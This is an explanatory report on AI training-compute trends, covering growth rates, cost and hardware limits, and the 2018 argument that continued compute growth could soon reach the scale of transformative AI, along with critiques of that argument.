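# Can AI training compute keep growing long enough to reach transformative scale?

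## The argument and the terms it uses

The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown several-fold a year since the early 2010s. Some forecasters think a few more years of this growth would take computing power through the levels at which someone is likely to train a system that transforms the economy. They also tend to think growth this fast has to end fairly soon, because money, electricity, chips and construction time all limit it. On this view, when such a system arrives depends heavily on how far computing power grows before the growth slows.

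Carey (2018) made an early version of the argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculating that the economy could sustain the trend of that time for at most 3.5 to 10 more years, but that even a few more years would take AI experiments past some plausible requirements for human-level AI. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument with newer numbers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) According to the guide, one to five more years of existing trends could be enough, but investment in computing and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

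### Training compute and how to count it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are essentially very large sets of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by trial and error. In voice recognition, an example from Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, the model receives an audio file, guesses what the speaker said, gets the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. Each guess and correction consists mostly of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second.

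OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from May 2018, estimated training compute in two ways. Where a developer had published enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations the model performs on one example, tripled that figure to include the learning step, and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time, and the fraction of the rated speed that chips reach in practice, usually about a third. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, the two methods gave about 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP (5e17 is a 5 followed by seventeen zeros). OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is enough for comparing quantities that differ by factors of thousands or millions.

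Recent training runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2e25 FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4e25. Meta trained the Llama model for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 1e15 operations a second. Running at full speed for 72 days, the chips would have completed about 1e26 operations, so they averaged roughly 40 percent of full speed.

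An order of magnitude is a tenfold increase. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 million times as much compute as AlexNet, or nearly eight orders of magnitude more. A growth factor is how many times larger a quantity becomes in one year. Something that grows 5x per year is 25 times larger after two years and 625 times larger after four. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used in frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, has grown roughly 5x per year since 2020. That means it doubles every 5.2 months and gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. By Epoch AI's comparison, this is faster than mobile phone adoption at its fastest (2x per year), solar capacity (1.5x) and human genome sequencing (3.3x).

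### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), added a more detailed one. Under it, a system qualifies if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. A system also qualifies if it could perform, unaided and at a similar cost to human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its center would also count if it became the main driver of the change.

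These tests concern effects on the world, so a system could pass while lacking human-like consciousness and many human abilities, for instance by dramatically speeding up a few important sciences. The term is therefore broader than both AGI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain).

Open Philanthropy reported that most people who met the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, tending to underestimate the scale of change it describes, possibly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To correct this impression, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

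A training run alone cannot bring about all of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when society measurably changes. In US manufacturing, productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, though software can spread much faster. Arguments from compute bear on when a system capable of transforming the economy first exists, not on how soon the economy then changes.

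### Why forecasters look at the size of a training run

Part of the reason is practical. OpenAI named three drivers of AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) and observed that only compute is easy to quantify. It chose the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of the biggest data center, as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Capability can also be measured, for example by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with 50% success. But a time horizon is measured on a model that already exists, whereas data centers under construction give some indication of future compute.

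The other reason is cost. Karnofsky explains that larger models can learn more complex tasks but need more computation for each practice attempt, and more still when the task is long, as in scientific research. A model that could do the hardest human work would therefore need an extremely expensive training run. Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this idea in 2020. Her report is known as Bio Anchors because it estimated the necessary compute by comparison with brains and other biological quantities. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra's framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, which turns the vague question of when transformative AI will arrive into two more concrete ones: how much compute would training take, and when could someone afford it? Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the remaining step as simple division of the gap between current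 and required compute by the rate at which compute is growing.

Sarma and colleagues credit such models with using measurable quantities and openly stated assumptions. But they see a weakness in the step from a given amount of compute to general intelligence, which they say is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

### The argument in four premises

Put formally, the argument runs as follows.

1. The training compute of frontier runs has grown several-fold a year.
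2. This growth will go on for at least a few more years.
3. The range of compute that developers cross in those years includes plausible values of the compute requirement, which is the unknown amount of training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with the algorithms of a given year.
4. A lab that has the compute will find algorithms able to use it.

Therefore, someone is likely to train a transformative system within that range.

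Past growth has been measured with modest uncertainty, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x per year. Continued growth is much less certain. It depends on the compute ceiling, the largest training run that money, power, chips or time permit by a given date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can do this only while they hold a limited share of the compute stock, which is all AI chips in operation, counted in H100-equivalents (multiples of one H100). Once their share is large, their growth will depend on total chip production. The computing power of new AI chips is growing about 2.5x per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, half the pace of frontier runs. Faster production would require more capital expenditure, the yearly spending on chips,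 data centers and other long-lived equipment, which for AI is already close to $1 trillion. New capacity also has a lead time, the delay between deciding to build it and using it. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies have already made many of the decisions that will set the size of the next runs.

The compute requirement is harder to pin down, partly because it falls every year with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Forecasters often handle this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that compute grows 3.6x per year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.0x, so effective compute grows nearly 11x per year. A forecaster can compare effective compute with a fixed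 requirement, or actual compute with a falling one, but comparing effective compute with a falling requirement would count algorithmic progress twice.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Developers could cross a range that includes some plausible values of the compute requirement without success being likely. If the plausible values span twenty orders of magnitude and developers cross three of them, most of the probability could lie outside those three. The argument needs some way to weight the values by likelihood.

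The premise about algorithms is the one premise nobody can check in advance. Karnofsky states it as an assumption that computing power is the bottleneck, and gives the main objection, which is that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to let the model practice the key task a huge number of times. That practice may be prohibitively difficult to arrange for something like original science. Karnofsky replies that if money, talent and computing power are plentiful and one weakness holds up progress, researchers will concentrate on that weakness and may well fix it. This is a reasonable answer for a forecast that runs over several decades, as Cotra's did, but it is weaker for an argument that relies on a few years of fast growth, because researchers would have to find the missing ideas within those years.

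Researchers disagree about how many ideas are missing. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that sees no principled reason for the regular relationship between compute and performance to break down, and another that thinks current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning. The record since 2020 favors the first camp. According to Astral Codex Ten, improvement over that period has come from compute, with no change of paradigm. But that record covers only the compute levels developers have already reached.

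The table matches each step to the sections that test it.

| Step in the argument | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|
| Frontier compute has grown several-fold a year | How fast training compute has grown, and why |
| The growth will continue for a few years | How long spending can keep growing; Power, chips, data and construction time |
| The range includes plausible requirements, with enough probability to matter | How much compute a transformative system might need; From compute crossed to a probability |
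| Labs will find algorithms to match | What past trends can say about a range no one has reached |
| The argument as a whole | The 2018 version of the argument and how it fared; What a slowdown, or a feedback from AI itself, would change |

### How many years to a target

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, then after t years it equals the present level times the growth factor to the power t. Setting this equal to a target and solving for t gives:

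years to a target = log(target / present) / log(growth factor)

If the logarithms are base 10, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover and the denominator is the number covered each year.

This report uses 5e26 FLOP as the present level of training compute. That is the approximate amount used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. The target is 2e29 FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible by 2030. This target reflects what developers might be able to build and is not an estimate of what transformative AI requires. It is 400 times the present level, or 2.6 orders of magnitude higher. If compute grows 5x per year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, it will reach the target in about 3.7 years.

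| Growth factor | What grows at about this rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Years from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 0.70 | 3.7 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of new AI chips since 2024 | 0.40 | 6.5 |
| 1.49x | Computing power per dollar of AI chips since 2023 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 1.3x | Computing power per dollar, on a slower assumption | 0.11 | 23 |

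The last two rows assume that developers stop raising their budgets and rely on price-performance, the computing power a dollar of hardware buys. The 49 percent yearly gain is Epoch AI's figure for recent years. The more cautious 1.3x is toward the low end of the range Carey used in 2018, a tenfold improvement every 4 to 12 years. Most of the gap between these rows and the top one comes from rising spending, since the cost of training has been growing about 3.5x per year.

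One year of 5x growth increases compute about as much as six years of 1.3x growth. If the fast growth lasts two more years, compute reaches 1.25e28 FLOP. If it then grows only because hardware gets cheaper, at 1.3x a year, the remaining sixteenfold increase takes more than ten years, for a total of almost 13. A third year of fast growth reduces the total to about seven and a half years.

Errors in the compute target matter much less when growth is fast. If the true requirement is ten times higher than a forecaster thought, the wait lengthens by 1.4 years at 5x growth per year, but by almost nine years at 1.3x. Errors in the starting point also matter less when growth is fast. A lab that had secretly completed a training run five times the size of Grok 4 would be one year ahead at the fast rate and six years ahead at the slow one.

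## How fast training compute has grown, and why

The growth factor of 5x per year comes from the most recent of several measurements. An early and widely cited one was about twice as high. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is roughly tenfold growth each year. (OpenAI first gave the figure as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded at the time.)

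### Why the estimates came down

OpenAI estimated the training compute behind well-known AI results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail. They ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Compute rose about 300,000-fold between the two. Doubling every 18 months, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced only a 12-fold rise. OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, although it considers those older estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten.

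*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found a similar break but slower growth after it. It estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) and about every six months since, or 4x per year. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the measurement with three times as many compute estimates, looking at two groups of models. "Notable" models had a highly cited paper, a record score on a recognized test, historical importance or many users. "Frontier" models were among the ten with the most training compute when released.

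| Measurement | Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Well-known results that used a lot of compute | 2012 to 2017 | About 10x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models | 2010 to 2022 | About 4x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
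| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x |

Much of the difference between OpenAI's figure and the later ones comes from AlphaGo Zero. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, it used about 1.5e23 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the 2020s, came out two and a half years later and used only twice as much, 3e23 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero was also unusual because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Growth therefore looks much faster in a trend that ends with AlphaGo Zero than in one that starts with it. When Epoch AI included AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, its estimate of growth after 2018 fell from 4.2x to 3.3x per year.

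Growth in training compute still slows around 2018 when the two AlphaGo systems are left out. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters of graphics chips (GPUs). Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble.

The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year between June 2017 and May 2024, but these models started with far less compute than the largest systems in other fields and spent the first three years catching up. Once the largest language models reached the frontier, around the release of GPT-3, their compute growth slowed to about 5x per year.

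Epoch AI checked its result by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x per year gives 1e25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x gives 3e25. GPT-4 took about 2e25. For December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out, the same rates give 4e25 and 8e25, and the model took an estimated 5e25. The growth rates came from data that included both models, which made the test easier to pass. Someone working in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, and would have projected between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

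The overall growth rate is fairly well established. Training compute rose from about 5e17 FLOP for AlexNet in 2012 to about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, an average of 5x per year. Growth was more than 10x per year before AlphaGo Zero and less than 3x per year after it. A growth rate measured over a few years can therefore depend heavily on one or two models.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

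Comparing AlexNet with Llama 3.1 405B shows how much each factor in a run's compute has changed.

| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000x |
| Rated speed of each chip, operations per second | 1.6e12 | 1e15 | About 630x |
| Training time | 5 to 6 days | 72 days | 13x |
| Fraction of rated speed reached | 33% | 40% | 1.2x |

These factors multiply to give the roughly 80-million-fold increase between the two models. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the increase came from using more chips and just over a third from using faster chips. Some of the extra speed came from doing arithmetic with fewer digits, which is accurate enough for training.

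Training runs grew partly because researchers found ways to use more chips together. According to OpenAI, most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software and equipment to train on more. Between 2014 and 2016, large runs used 10 to 100, but splitting the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. New methods, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once, then allowed runs to make good use of more chips.

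Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 in models that ranked among the ten largest of their time. The number of chips grew 1.7x per year, training time 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. The number of chips therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in compute, training time for a third, and chip speed for the rest. Chips also reached a slightly higher fraction of their rated speed each year, but Epoch AI left this out because it had data for only 22 models. The three factors multiply to less than the measured 4.2x growth in compute because developers often disclose one factor and not another. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3x per year, close to the direct measurement.

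Forecasting how long developers can afford this growth requires separating increases in spending from improvements in price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Chip speed alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from higher spending, because faster chips may also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5x per year and price-performance 1.49x per year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2x per year, close to the measured growth of training compute.

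Longer runs are part of the cost, since a run that lasts twice as long uses twice as many chip-hours. Across 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4x per year since 2020. Removing that from the 3.5x growth in cost leaves 2.5x for spending per day of training. The growth therefore splits roughly as follows:

- spending per day of training: 2.5x per year, a little over half of the total on a logarithmic scale
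- price-performance: 1.5x per year, about a quarter
- longer runs: 1.4x per year, about a fifth

These rates cover somewhat different periods, so the split is approximate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives an older estimate that total training cost grew 2.4x per year. Even with the recent gains in price-performance, that would explain compute growth of only about 3.6x per year, so the newer cost estimate fits the other measurements better. Under either estimate, higher spending has contributed more than better hardware. Longer runs will probably stop contributing first, because developers gain little from a run of more than about nine months.

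### What is known about the largest runs

Grok 4, from July 2025, has the largest published estimate of training compute. Its predecessor, Grok-3, used almost as much, at 4.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP includes Grok-3 and only one other model with an estimate above 1e26, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its estimate is 1.5e26 FLOP, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

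Few leading developers now publish enough detail to count a training run's operations or to calculate them from the number of chips and the training time. For Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI instead estimated compute by dividing the known cost by the price of renting chips.

When none of this is available, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. It then takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the known compute of other models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 percent interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when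 the true figure was 1.0e24.

The method has become less useful for the newest models. Because of algorithmic progress, a curve fitted to older models overstates the training compute of newer ones. Epoch AI also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than other models trained with the same compute.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, which it considers accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At 5x growth per year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth and a thirtyfold error more than two years. These errors matter less for a trend that covers several orders of magnitude, but they make it hard to tell whether the growth rate has changed in the past year.

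Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to use more compute effectively in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

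OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said its training was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he would not discuss the model's size or design. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the run was OpenAI's largest so far and took place at the Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the chips were Grace Blackwells (The Next Web, 2026).

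This is enough for a rough estimate. A Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100s. That matches the capacity Epoch AI estimates for the site in late December 2025. Running for three months at 30 percent of their rated speed, these chips would perform about 6e26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4 required. More chips or a longer run would raise the total, but the size of the site limits how far. It grew to about 510,000 H100-equivalents in late May. If OpenAI had used the whole site for Astra from late December until the day of release, at the 40 percent that Meta achieved with Llama, the total would have been about 3e27 FLOP. (These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit arithmetic some developers use could as much as double them.)

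If training compute had grown 5x per year from Grok 4, it would also have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra probably fell short of that trend, and would have matched it only under very generous assumptions. One model is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since another lab may have trained a larger one. For forecasts that start from 5e26 FLOP, even the generous estimate for Astra would move the starting point forward by only about a year.

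Less is known about the training compute of Anthropic's and Google's models. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, but we can't tell from a high score how much compute went into training. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the Fable models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guessed from the speed, price and knowledge of Claude Fable 5 that it might be the largest model from any company. It is hard to estimate Gemini 4's compute from previous generations, because Epoch AI judged only that Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro were probably above 1e25 FLOP and gave no estimate for either.

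### Runs, labs, data centers and world supply

The compute used in the largest training run has been growing faster than three other quantities that are easy to confuse with it. Training compute is a total number of operations, while the other three are capacities to perform operations. Epoch AI converts capacity into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

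| Quantity | Recent figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) | 5x since 2020 |
| Compute of one lab, OpenAI | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | About 4x in 2024 and 2025 |
| Largest data center | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (November 2026) | About 3.3x since August 2024 |
| New capacity worldwide, measured by chips sold each quarter | 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter from Broadcom alone (2026) | 2.5x since 2024 |

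The figures for labs cover all the computing power they use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported electrical power of about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts for those dates. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

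Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips Google owns more easily than how Google divides them between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Anthropic had about 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. The order may have changed since. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

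The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A site's size limits what someone could train there, but actual training runs may be far smaller. At 40 percent of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten days. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) similarly estimated how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest site of the time could complete in a month. Labs also need this computing capacity for experiments and serving users.

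Larger sites and longer runs together nearly explain the growth of training compute. If the largest site's computing capacity grows 3.3x per year and runs get 1.4x longer each year, the compute used by a run that takes a constant share of the site grows about 4.6x per year. This comparison mixes different periods, but it shows how longer runs can make training compute grow faster than site capacity.

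New capacity worldwide has grown the slowest of the four. It grew about 6x in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. Some of the data suggest further slowing, but Bogaart and colleagues note that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Supply can also jump, as it did when Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

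Chips sold each quarter add to the stock of compute, which exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3x per year since 2022. That is faster than current sales growth because it includes the surge of 2023. If sales continue to grow 2.5x per year, the stock's growth will slow toward 2.5x per year too.

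### What a training budget leaves out

Labs use most of their research compute to test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release, rather than for the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only 9.6 percent of it on final runs.

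Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train their released models and converted it to dollars, using assumed rental prices and fractions of rated chip speed. By this estimate, final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model whose compute is uncertain, and it falls to 12.2 percent without the company's video models. Final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

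A "training budget" can mean the cost of the final training run or the cost of all the research compute, which is five to ten times as much. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at 30 percent of their rated speed, a run of 5e26 FLOP costs about $0.9 billion. A company that spent a tenth of its research compute on final runs would need about $9 billion for the whole program. The cost of the final run is closer to what a competitor would pay to copy the model after learning which methods work, while the larger figure is closer to the cost of finding those methods.

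Spending on the final training run and total spending on research compute can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Looking only at the final run would suggest that OpenAI had cut back. A lab can also enlarge its final run without buying more chips. Raising the final run's share of research compute from 10 to 50 percent would make the run five times larger, equal to a year of growth at the recent rate. But the lab would have far less compute left for experiments and could not repeat the increase.

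## The 2018 version of the argument and how it fared

Carey wrote the essay in July 2018, soon after OpenAI published its measurement of compute growth. Carey set out the assumptions and arithmetic in full, so we can now check which parts held up.

### When the money would run out

Carey needed to know how fast the cost of the largest experiments was rising, how much they cost in 2018, and the most anyone would pay for one.

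The first number combines two rates. Compute grew about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the more recent one. Cheaper hardware therefore offset only a small part of the growth, and Carey calculated that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The calculation contains a small slip. A tenfold increase every 0.97 years is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, but Carey's formula uses 0.97. With the correct rate, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the limits below arrive a few months sooner.)

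Carey used a starting cost of $10 million, for AlphaGo Zero's final training run and the experiments that led up to it. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects shared it. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices. Carey guessed that computing cost Google about a tenth of what its customers paid, which put the final run at around $3 million.

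Carey then set two spending caps. A company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project took about that share at its peak, and NASA took about half as much during the Apollo program.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per order of magnitude, a company would reach its cap in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government's cap is ten times higher, so a government would reach it in 5 to 6 years. The ten-year end of Carey's range also depends on specialized chips making computation 1,000 times cheaper than ordinary progress would, which would add 3 to 4 years. For the trend to continue much longer than a decade, the whole economy would have to grow at least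 tenfold a year.

Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, noting that the trend could stop sooner if, for example, AI research proved less economically useful than expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by then no private company would be able to afford to keep up.

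### What the growth would pass on the way

The essay measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine performing 1e15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6e19 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6e23 FLOP. Carey compared three milestones with the compute the trend would reach.

The first is the compute needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood. Suppose an AI had this much compute, a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, and similar built-in knowledge and data. Carey reasoned that it should then be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an 18-year-old can. Estimates of the brain's computing power, which AI Impacts had collected, ran from 3e13 operations a second to 1e25. The lowest came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the highest was for simulating the brain's chemistry in detail. The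 median was 1e18, roughly what it would take to simulate every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of a neuron's electrical behavior. Eighteen years is 5.7e8 seconds, so:

1e18 operations per second × 5.7e8 seconds = 5.7e26 FLOP, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days

This is about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or just under 12 doublings. At 3.5 months per doubling, the trend would reach that level in about 3.5 years, around the time the cost reached the lower end of the corporate limit.

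The second milestone allows for AI systems that learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games against itself before it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would need almost 300 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for that long would take about 9e27 FLOP at the median estimate, and the trend would have needed another 14 months to reach it.

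The third is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of the brain. Carey took this approach from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who considered 1e25 neurons running for a billion years, at 1 to 1e10 operations per neuron per second. The total is between 3e41 and 3e51 FLOP, far beyond what the trend could reach.

Carey thought AGI would be easier to reach than the evolution milestone suggests, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm instead of leaving a computer to search for it. But AGI could, in Carey's view, arrive either before or after the Go milestone. That milestone could be too low, because general intelligence should take more practice than one board game. It could also be too high. The original AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, and simulating a brain may take much more computation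 than the brain uses for thinking.

The essay also gives a rough check that doesn't rely on a brain estimate. If AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, in some combination of capabilities, compute and research, then AGI was more than six years away in 2018.

### The same data as bad news

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's measurement. People in 2018 already knew what AI systems could do, so learning that these systems had used far more compute than anyone thought meant that each increase in compute had achieved less than people had believed. The growth was also less sustainable than they had assumed, because it was so fast.

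Suppose AI had gained ten points on some measure of capability while observers believed compute had grown tenfold. They would have concluded that each tenfold increase in compute brought ten points. If compute had really grown 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would have brought fewer than two. While the fast growth continues, yearly progress is the same either way, because the faster growth offsets the lower return. But once compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, progress slows by much more than the observers would have expected.

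Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because people usually read rapidly rising inputs this way in other fields. In drug development, spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed about the same, and the industry treats this as a problem. Anyone who treats AI differently should explain why.

Garfinkel also said that a good explanation would have to estimate the compute needed to match the brain without relying on recent returns to compute. It would then have to show that this much compute will become available before growth hits its limits, and that having it is nearly enough to train systems that can do a large portion of what people do. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would only bring the date forward, say from ten years away to five, without making the argument more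 likely to be right.

This is a good criticism of anyone who sees fast compute growth by itself as evidence for AGI. Carey's argument does have the form Garfinkel asked for, but its third step assumes that someone finds an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

### A reply from 2019

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post, responds to both of them. It treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, so if compute is higher than people thought, either capability is also higher or algorithms are worse. Garfinkel lowers the estimate of algorithm quality, which makes sense if we can observe capability precisely. The post accepts this as the default but leaves some room to raise the estimate of capability, since nobody knew how far a system like AlphaGo Zero was from human-level intelligence on any absolute scale.

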